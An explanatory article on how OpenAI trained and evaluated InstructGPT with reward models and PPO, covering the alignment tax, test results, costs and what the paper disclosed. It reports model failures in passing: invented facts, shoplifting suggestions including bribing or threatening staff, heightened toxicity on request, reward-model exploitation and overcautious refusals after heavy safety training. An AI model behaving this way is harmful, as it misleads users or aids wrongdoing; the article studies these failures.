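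The score also depends on what labelers could notice. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. This kept some guesses out of the reward model's training data but left fewer comparisons on difficult subjects. The reward model still scores any answer on those subjects, based on what labelers preferred elsewhere. If labelers cannot tell a correct dosage from an incorrect one, their rankings don't train the model to score the correct answer higher.

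## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

With the reward model standing in for the labelers, one round of training has five steps:

1. Software draws a customer prompt, such as a request for a story about a frog.
2. The model in training writes an answer of up to about 1,000 tokens, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
3. The reward model scores the finished answer.
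4. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning computes how probable it would have made the same answer. The software subtracts a penalty that grows as the model in training makes the answer likelier than the frozen copy does.
5. PPO makes the tokens of the answer more probable if it earned more than expected, and less probable if it earned less.

Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, where each pull of the lever is a separate round. The model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. In chess, by contrast, each move changes the position the player faces next. Since the episode ends before the user can reply, a clarifying question could earn reward only if the reward model scored the question itself highly, not because it led to a better answer later.

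Within an episode, PPO still treats each token as a separate step. Only the complete answer is scored, and the score is not discounted for earlier tokens, so the first word can receive as much credit as the last. Stiennon and colleagues had used the same arrangement for summaries.

### The objective

In simplified notation, the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues train the model to maximise is

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

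$\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first two averages are taken over customer prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. In the first term, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.

The second term is the KL penalty. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives to its answer and the probability that the starting model, $\pi_0$, gives to the same answer. OpenAI had briefly fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on demonstrations. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum over its tokens. OpenAI set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.02.

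The third term is ordinary next-token training on passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training data, and $\gamma$ controls its weight. The paper calls the models trained with $\gamma = 0$ "PPO" and those trained with the third term "PPO-ptx". Unless stated otherwise, "InstructGPT" in the paper refers to the PPO-ptx models.

Suppose a 100-token answer scores 1.5 and its log-probability ratios sum to 20, which means that the model in training made each token about 22% more probable on average than the starting model did. The penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which leaves a reward of 1.1. Another answer to the same prompt scores 1.3, but its ratios sum to 5. Its reward is 1.2, so training favours it despite its lower score.

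The sum can be negative for a single answer, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. Its average over the answers that the model in training writes can't be negative. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from settling on a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Answers that differ too much from those can score well without being good. OpenAI had already used such a penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), either with a constant $\beta$ or with one that changed during training to hold the divergence at a target. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers rated models best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly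 when it was 0 or 2.

A penalty of that size is a weak restraint on its own. For a given prompt, some algebra shows that the first two terms of the objective are highest when the model gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers that the starting model considers equally likely, with scores of 1.5 and 1.4. The reward model's formula implies a 52% chance that a labeler prefers the first, which is little better than a coin toss. Yet at the optimum the first answer would be $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or about 148, times as likely as the second. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this exponential weighting concentrates probability on a narrow set of answers as optimization proceeds. OpenAI presumably stopped training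 well before that optimum, in which case the length of training restrained the model along with the penalty.

### How PPO turns a reward into an update

Reward-model scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a reward of 1.1 may be poor for an easy prompt and excellent for a difficult one. PPO therefore compares the reward with the value function's estimate of it, which is based on the prompt and the tokens written so far. The reward minus this estimate is the *advantage*. If the estimate is 1.4, a reward of 1.1 gives an advantage of −0.3, and PPO makes the answer's tokens less likely. If the estimate is 0.5, the advantage is 0.6, and PPO makes them more likely.

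The value function also helps assign credit within an answer. If its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over the opening sentence of a story, the tokens in that sentence probably helped, even if the story later gets worse. OpenAI gave the value function its own parameters, separate from those of the model being trained. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues had found that this separation kept early updates to the value function from damaging what the language model had already learned.

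Knowing which tokens to make more likely doesn't determine how far to move them. An advantage is a noisy estimate from one sampled answer, and a large update based on it can ruin the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to limit such updates. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. With $\hat A_t$ for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

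$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The table follows a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it.

| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Smaller value | Effect on the next update |
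|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Pushes the probability up |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No push |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No push |
| −1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Pushes the probability down |

In the second and third rows, the token's probability has already moved more than 20% in the right direction, so moving it further doesn't increase the objective. In the last row, the token has become more likely despite its negative advantage, perhaps as a side effect of updates based on other answers. Taking the smaller value means the correction still applies in full.

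Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot far worse than random. Their networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the experiment supports clipping in general but not any particular setting for a language model.

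Clipping restrains how far the model moves from the version that generated the current batch of answers. That version changes with every batch, so hundreds of small changes could still add up to a large one. The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model throughout training.

### Training settings

OpenAI trained every InstructGPT model for 256,000 episodes, using each prompt about eight times. The main settings were:

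| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 512 answers, split into 8 minibatches of 64 |
| Number of batches | 500, for about 4,000 updates |
| Clip ratio $\epsilon$ | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.02 |
| Pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ | 27.8 for PPO-ptx, 0 for PPO |
| Original training passages | 8 per episode for PPO-ptx |
| Reward model | 6 billion parameters |
| Value function | 6 billion parameters, copied at the start from the reward model |

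The model trained on each batch only once before writing new answers. At the first minibatch it had not yet been updated, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. Even at the eighth and last, it was only seven updates away from the version that wrote the answers, so clipping probably had less effect here than in uses of PPO that go over each batch many times.

Ouyang and colleagues tuned several settings by asking labelers to rate the resulting models. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a batch size of 512 did best among five sizes from 64 to 1,024. For the two smaller models, every plain PPO run with a learning rate above about eight millionths diverged, meaning that training broke down. PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate. The researchers could try only two learning rates on the 175-billion-parameter model, so its settings may have been further from the best ones.

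### The alignment tax

Labelers liked the PPO models' answers, but these models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. They worried that if making a model follow its users' intentions weakened its other abilities, developers and customers would have a reason to prefer the unaligned version.

They report losses on four tests in particular. SQuADv2 asks questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP asks questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. The fourth test is translation from French to English. For the 175-billion-parameter models, the scores out of 100 were:

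| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
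| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With worked examples in the prompt, plain PPO lowered the model's scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. But on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from a passage, the PPO model scored 71% with examples, compared with 61% for GPT-3.

Some of the loss may come from a change in style. SQuADv2 and DROP are scored by how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and translation scores depend on matching phrases. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences adds words that aren't in the reference, so a correct reply can lose points. On HellaSwag, where the model rates fixed options, plain PPO lost only 3 or 4 points. Ouyang and colleagues didn't separate style from ability, so we don't know how much each contributed to the loss.

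### Mixing in ordinary text

To reduce the tax, the researchers added the third term of the objective. For every minibatch, the software computes one gradient from the rewards and another from passages of GPT-3's original training text, multiplies the second by 27.8, and adds the two. The model keeps training on next-token prediction while it learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A full run uses about 2 million of these passages.

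Ouyang and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying a range of values. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Larger values lowered the reward-model score but hardly changed labelers' ratings, and 27.8 worked for all three model sizes. With four passages per episode, the model often became worse at predicting ordinary text as training went on. Labelers gave better ratings to models from preliminary runs with 32, but those runs took several times as long. As a compromise, the researchers used eight, which doubled the training time.

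With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered all of the performance the 175-billion-parameter model had lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of what it had lost on DROP and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Without examples, it recovered about four-fifths of the loss on SQuADv2 and two-thirds on translation, but only 15% on DROP. Ouyang and colleagues list SQuADv2, DROP and translation as the tests on which PPO-ptx still lagged behind GPT-3, but the largest model lagged on SQuADv2 only without examples.

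The DROP result probably has little to do with reinforcement learning. The SFT baseline, trained only on demonstrations, scored almost as badly without examples in the prompt but matched GPT-3 with them. The model evidently kept the ability but no longer used it in the expected way unless the prompt showed how.

A stronger KL penalty would have been a simpler remedy, since it also limits how much the model changes. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with $\gamma$ set to 0. They raised $\beta$ as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value, and measured the divergence from GPT-3 rather than from the fine-tuned starting model. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. They concluded that the original training text was critical. This may be because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts,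 so it restrains the model most where OpenAI wanted it to change. It doesn't directly protect how the model handles a passage from DROP, whereas the objective's third term trains the model on a broad sample of the web.

PPO-ptx slowed the decline but did not stop it. When the researchers doubled the training of the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 512,000 episodes, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. They also warned that training on unfiltered web text may bring back undesirable behaviour from that text, and suggested filtering out toxic material first.

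### Whether later models still pay the tax

Researchers were still measuring an alignment tax in 2026, though its size varied widely. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on human comparisons with DPO, a later method that needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. They averaged scores on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and mathematics. Training on comparisons about harmlessness cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 76.9 to 71.4 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 81.5 to 80.0. Both models had already had instruction training, so these losses add to any earlier tax.

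Kim and colleagues then selected the 5% of comparisons they expected to disturb the model least. Training on these reduced the Llama model's loss from 5.4 points to 0.9, but training on a random 5% reduced it to 1.1, so most of the protection came from using less data. Selection made more difference to how well the model learned the preferences. Its accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose by 10.8 points with the selected comparisons, 7.0 with the random sample and 8.7 with the full dataset.

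Some later work casts doubt on reinforcement learning as the cause of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that it preserved earlier abilities significantly better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on a new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT's results seem to point the other way, since at the largest size plain PPO lost far more than the SFT baseline on SQuADv2 and translation. But OpenAI didn't compare the two at equal performance on customers' prompts, where labelers preferred PPO. It also trained against a learned reward model, whose errors PPO could exploit, and started PPO from models already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

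*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats the alignment tax as dependent on training and testing conditions. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Test scores can also miss part of the tax, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) defines to include the difficulty of implementing a technique as well as lost ability. By that definition, the doubled training time that PPO-ptx needed to recover some of its scores is also part of the tax. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* reports that small amounts of safety data do little harm to standard test scores, but too much safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones.

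## How InstructGPT was tested and what the tests found

The main evidence for InstructGPT is how people judged its answers, because its scores on several public language tests fell after reinforcement learning. For their main test, Ouyang and colleagues used 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,800 customers whose data they had kept out of training. The prompts were short, with a median of 49 tokens. Labelers ranked the models' answers to each prompt, and the researchers calculated how often each model beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose that model as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group.

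The tests included GPT-3 in two forms, one given the customer's prompt as written and the other given the same prompt after a prefix of worked examples intended to make GPT-3 follow instructions. To find a good prefix, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, two of the paper's authors, each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and proposed their two best. They chose one of Almeida's because it gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

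The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, public collections of language tasks with written instructions.

### Which answers labelers preferred

Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 with the prefix did better, the SFT models better still, and the two kinds of model trained with reinforcement learning, PPO and PPO-ptx, did best and about equally well. At the largest size, InstructGPT had these win rates:

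| Opponent, 175 billion parameters | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT baseline | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the prefix. Ouyang and colleagues chart how often each model beat the SFT baseline, but they give no direct win rate between the two.

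The small InstructGPT was better than the large GPT-3 at doing what people asked, but it had not acquired the large model's abilities. On HellaSwag, one of the public language tests, it scored 56% with worked examples and the large GPT-3 scored 79%. An early commentary, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, credited the small model with "equal performance" using about 100 times fewer parameters, but that is true only of labelers' preferences on customers' prompts.

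The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for early InstructGPT models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. The second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first.

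### What reinforcement learning added to imitation

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT baseline is the paper's best measure of what the second and third training stages added to imitating demonstrations. GPT-3 prompted with worked examples did about as well against InstructGPT as the SFT baseline did, so an hour of prompt writing may have achieved much of what the demonstrations did.

The gain can't all be credited to the reinforcement learning algorithm, because InstructGPT also benefited from labelers' rankings, mostly on customers' prompts, whereas the SFT baseline learned mainly from prompts that labelers wrote. A model trained to imitate the answers that labelers ranked highest might have closed some of the gap without PPO. Ouyang and colleagues propose a similar method for future work, and *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* suggests separating the effects of the algorithm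 and the preference data.

### Why public task collections did worse

The researchers trained the FLAN and T0 models on about a million examples each and kept the version of each with the highest reward-model score, which in both cases had trained on 896,000. The SFT baseline had 12,725 demonstrations, yet the FLAN model beat it only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues call both models "slightly worse" than the baseline, but the baseline beat them by about the same margin as InstructGPT beat the baseline.

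OpenAI's researchers suggest two reasons why InstructGPT did better than models fine-tuned on public datasets. First, public datasets are built around tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to build a public dataset as varied as what real users type.

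InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because its training prompts and the test prompts came from the same source. The result shows that FLAN and T0 were a poor match for OpenAI's customers, but a test built from academic tasks might have favoured them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that training on both kinds of data would produce the most broadly capable model.

Win rates against a shared baseline are more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring the gaps between them. Based on how InstructGPT and FLAN each did against the SFT baseline, InstructGPT should beat FLAN 87% of the time by the Bradley–Terry formula used for the reward model. When the two were compared directly, InstructGPT won 78% of the time.

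### Invented facts

Labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's when a task, such as summarizing an article, called for using only information in the prompt. Only about 12% of the test prompts were of this kind, and both figures combine results from three model sizes.

OpenAI's January announcement also gave a figure for the SFT models, which were trained only to imitate demonstrations. It reported that GPT-3 invented facts 41.4% of the time, InstructGPT 17.2% and the SFT models 7.8%. Imitating demonstrations had cut the rate by about four-fifths, but the models that had also been through reinforcement learning invented facts about twice as often as the SFT models. OpenAI does not explain this difference, or why its figure for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's.

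One possible reason is that the SFT models learned from very short demonstrations, and a short answer leaves less room for invention. Labelers may also have rewarded fuller answers without noticing or minding what the model had made up. This would fit a sample in the paper where the prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler's demonstration lists only the ingredients, while InstructGPT listed 8 zucchini, a pound of ground beef and 8 ounces of mushrooms. These amounts make its list look more useful in a shop, but none of them are in the recipe.

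Ouyang and colleagues tested factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer, so the main measure is the share of answers that are both true and informative. Automatic scoring put that share at 25% for the largest GPT-3 and 69% for the largest InstructGPT. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, pointed out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. Human raters found improvements that Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant".

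In the introduction to the March 2022 version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gives true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year.

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was an exception. Human raters judged it slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though labelers preferred it to the full GPT-3.

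The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. InstructGPT then tended to give true but uninformative answers. Automatic scoring rated 82% of the largest model's answers true, but only 49% both true and informative.

### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences from a public dataset called RealToxicityPrompts and had them write the rest. They chose more toxic openings than is usual for this test, so the absolute scores are high. Software called the Perspective API rated each continuation, with higher scores for more toxic text. The average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models depended heavily on the instruction:

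| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that when told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, though its average toxicity score was only 16% lower. Labelers who rated continuations of 1,729 of the openings found the same pattern in these two conditions. When told to use offensive language, InstructGPT became much more toxic than GPT-3, because training had made it more responsive to both kinds of instruction.

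Labelers rated the SFT baseline the least toxic of the three models, but they also liked its continuations least and found them the least plausible. The researchers suspected that the model was writing very short or broken text. On customers' prompts, OpenAI found no significant improvement in sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups or encouragement of abuse, all of which were already rare in GPT-3's answers.

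The bias tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". If $p$ is the share of probability that the model gives to the first sentence, the score is the entropy of its choice:

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Scores range from 0, for a model that is certain of one sentence in a pair, to 1, for a model that splits its probability evenly between the two. On CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,508 such pairs, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.410 and the largest InstructGPT 0.413. On Winogender, which has 120 pairs about people's occupations, they averaged 0.735 and 0.737. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure.

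When the researchers asked for respectful, unbiased text, InstructGPT's entropy score on CrowS-Pairs fell to 0.243, which by this measure means more bias. For a single pair of sentences, that is like going from a probability split of about 92 to 8 to one of about 96 to 4. Entropy measures only how strongly a model prefers one sentence, so a consistent preference for the less stereotyped sentence would also count as bias. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in which sentences the models preferred, and concluded that the models had become more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypical.

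### Examples of error

The paper includes several prompts that the researchers picked to show InstructGPT's weaknesses. One was the question of why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The largest model wrote that there were many theories, suggested that a sock might help the brain leave its altered state, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories. The researchers suspected that the training data contained few questions with false premises.

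When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It listed factors such as the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, then said the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers attributed this hedging partly to their own instructions. They had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT also did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

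InstructGPT failed in a different way when asked how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3 responded with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT followed the request, as its training encouraged, and suggested swapping bar codes, hiding goods in clothing, and bribing or threatening an employee. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such answers to their decision to put helpfulness first when they collected the training data.

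### Different standards for training and testing

For the final tests, the researchers reversed that priority and told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. Labelers could still rate an answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

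The researchers said the testing standard, which put harmlessness first, reflected what they really cared about. They had not used it in training because a model that follows it must sometimes refuse requests, and they had not settled when it should. The model could also learn to refuse innocent requests, and different applications would need different rules.

This mismatch makes the win rates harder to interpret. InstructGPT won under a standard that its reward model had not learned, which suggests that its advantage did not depend on labelers applying exactly the same rules as before. The two standards probably favor the same reply on most prompts, since a good product description is usually good by either one. They conflict on a few prompts, like the one about theft, where GPT-3's useless reply does less harm, and an average over all prompts can't show how InstructGPT performed on those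 few.

The labelers also had to guess what the customers wanted. They marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear, and they could have misread the intent of others. The paper contains no ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. The second group of labelers helps check the first group's tastes, but both groups worked for the same researchers.

The tested models also differed from the ones OpenAI was selling. OpenAI explained in a footnote to its announcement that the models on its API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

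### What the training cost

Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and training the largest InstructGPT took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. At a quadrillion operations per second, the runs would take about five days, two months and ten years. Together, the two fine-tuning runs used 1.8% as much computing as GPT-3. This excludes experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues write that even with those and the data collection, the cost was a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

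According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, InstructGPT required about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Divided among 40 contractors, that is 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. At $15 an hour, the rate NBC News later reported for some ChatGPT contractors, the wages would total $300,000.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, because RLHF had improved helpfulness on their customers' tasks more than a hundredfold increase in model size had. Any company that already had a large base model could align it with a few dozen contractors and a small fraction of the computing used to train it. A company with less money could use a model small enough to run cheaply, which might please users more than GPT-3 did.

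The estimate doesn't include the cost of the customers' prompts, which OpenAI collected through a service it was already running. A rival without such a service would have to find another source of prompts. OpenAI nevertheless described this kind of fine-tuning as "low-hanging fruit" and hoped its results would inspire others in the industry to invest more in aligning their models.

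## What the paper disclosed and what OpenAI kept back

A rival company with a large base model could learn from the paper how to train its own InstructGPT, but it could not obtain OpenAI's data, models or software. Ouyang and colleagues described the training down to the numerical precision of the weights and the decay rate of their running average. On the checklist required for the NeurIPS version, they answered no when asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results.

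### What a rival could take

The table lists what OpenAI made public and what a rival would still have needed.

| Item | What OpenAI published | What a rival still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | All three stages, with formulas for the reward model and reinforcement learning | Skill, to write the software |
| Settings | Learning rates, batch sizes and coefficients | Some retuning for a different base model |
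| Size of the reward model | The finding that 6 billion parameters were enough for every InstructGPT model | Nothing |
| Dataset make-up | Numbers, lengths, sources and categories of prompts | Nothing |
| Failed variants | Several, most with an explanation | Nothing |
| Labeling instructions | Full text for the final tests, but not for collecting training data | Skill, to write its own |
| Output samples | Answers from GPT-3 and InstructGPT on public tests | Nothing |
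| Training code | None | Skill and time |
| Model weights | None, though customers could pay to use some of the models | A base model, or a great deal of money to train one |
| GPT-3's training data | Its sources and how OpenAI filtered them | Skill, and money for computing |
| Customers' prompts | Invented examples in the same style | Users and time |
| Demonstrations | A few examples | Money |
| Comparisons | None | Money |

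A rival could have paid people to replace most of the human feedback. The wages, estimated at $300,000, would have been a small expense for a company that could afford to train a large base model. OpenAI's comparisons might not have helped a rival much anyway. A reward model is most reliable on the kinds of answers that labelers have ranked, so a rival would have wanted rankings of its own model's answers.

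The missing weights were a bigger obstacle for universities and small companies than for the largest AI developers, which already had base models of their own. Training GPT-3 had taken about 60 times as much computing as the largest InstructGPT run, so a smaller organisation could not easily train a replacement. Ouyang and colleagues describe their method as starting from "a pretrained language model", and they cite Google's Switch Transformer and LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher alongside OpenAI's models. Google and DeepMind could apply the method to their own models without GPT-3's weights.

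Customers' prompts were probably the hardest item to replace. OpenAI had collected them by running a service that thousands of people used, and a company without such a service could not quickly buy an equivalent. The paper did explain how to begin without one, as OpenAI had, by using prompts written by labelers. Ouyang and colleagues also published the mix of tasks and several dozen invented prompts modelled on real ones, including a request to rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 and another to write a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents. A rival could have hired people to write thousands more in the same proportions.

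Some of the invented prompts show why that might not have been enough. One reads "start with where", and another is a line about playing Call of Duty, repeated four times. Someone paid to think up tasks is unlikely to write either, but a model sold to the public has to respond to whatever people type.

Privacy was an obvious reason for OpenAI not to release its customers' prompts. OpenAI had told customers in a Playground notice that it might train future models on what they typed, but this did not give it permission to publish the prompts. Privacy is a weaker explanation for withholding labelers' answers to prompts written by labelers.

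The failed variants may have helped a rival more than the exact settings, which it would have had to adjust for its own model. They included shuffling all the ranked pairs together, a 175-billion-parameter reward model and a stronger KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues also report that they stopped asking labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how people would use it. A well-funded rival would presumably have solved these problems on its own, but only after paying for failed training runs and wasted labeling.

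### The project's repository

OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, has a model card that briefly describes the models' intended uses and limitations, samples of GPT-3's and InstructGPT's output on public tests, and links to two sets of labeling instructions. It lists no training code. SourceForge, which hosts a copy, describes the repository as an archive to support the paper rather than a full implementation of the method.

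OpenAI had shared more of its earlier work on summaries, for which Stiennon and colleagues released code to run their models. Anyone who wanted to reproduce InstructGPT had to write the reinforcement learning software from the paper's description or adapt code from other projects. Skilled engineers could do this, but a description leaves out small choices that can determine whether training works, and other developers later had to rediscover some of them.

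The labeling instructions are specific. They tell labelers not to assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" is the president of the United States. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the output should not invent an excuse for missing the event, but an email to Socrates may include made-up details. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer rejects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading.

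Both sets of instructions are for evaluating models, one in the final tests on customers' prompts and the other in the toxicity test. Neither is what labelers followed when they produced the training data, and OpenAI put helpfulness first only in training. A rival that collected comparisons under the published rules would have trained its reward model to a different standard from OpenAI's. The resulting model might have been more cautious, and the rival would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request.

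### The models that customers used

The paper was also misleading about OpenAI's product, because the InstructGPT models on sale when it came out had not been trained with the full method. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI presented RLHF as its core technique for training InstructGPT. It mentioned only in a footnote that the models on sale were trained with a slightly different method, which it promised to describe in a later publication.

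Many readers missed the footnote. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects an earlier post about text-davinci-002, one of these models. The earlier post described mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving nearly the same answer when it could give many different ones, and attributed it in its title to RLHF. The writer learned that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF only after discussing the behaviour over several months with dozens of people, none of whom had pointed out the mistake.

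OpenAI later published a "Model index for researchers" that named the other method FeedME. OpenAI has since removed the page, but an archived copy exists. According to the index descriptions reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It made text-davinci-003 using PPO with reward models trained on comparisons.

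In FeedME, labelers rate a batch of answers from 1 to 7, the developer keeps only those with the top rating, and the model learns to imitate them. This requires no reward model or reinforcement learning, and it uses the ratings that the reward model's loss ignored. FeedME trains on a fixed set of good answers, whereas PPO generates new answers throughout training and can lower the probability of bad ones.

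*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) also covers the base models, which changed too. The table includes davinci-instruct-beta, OpenAI's first instruction-following model.

| Model on the API | Base model | Training after the base model | Match with the paper's InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | First stage only |
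| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME | Same base model, different method |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, trained on text and computer code | FeedME | Different base model and method |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 series | PPO with a reward model | Similar method, different base model |

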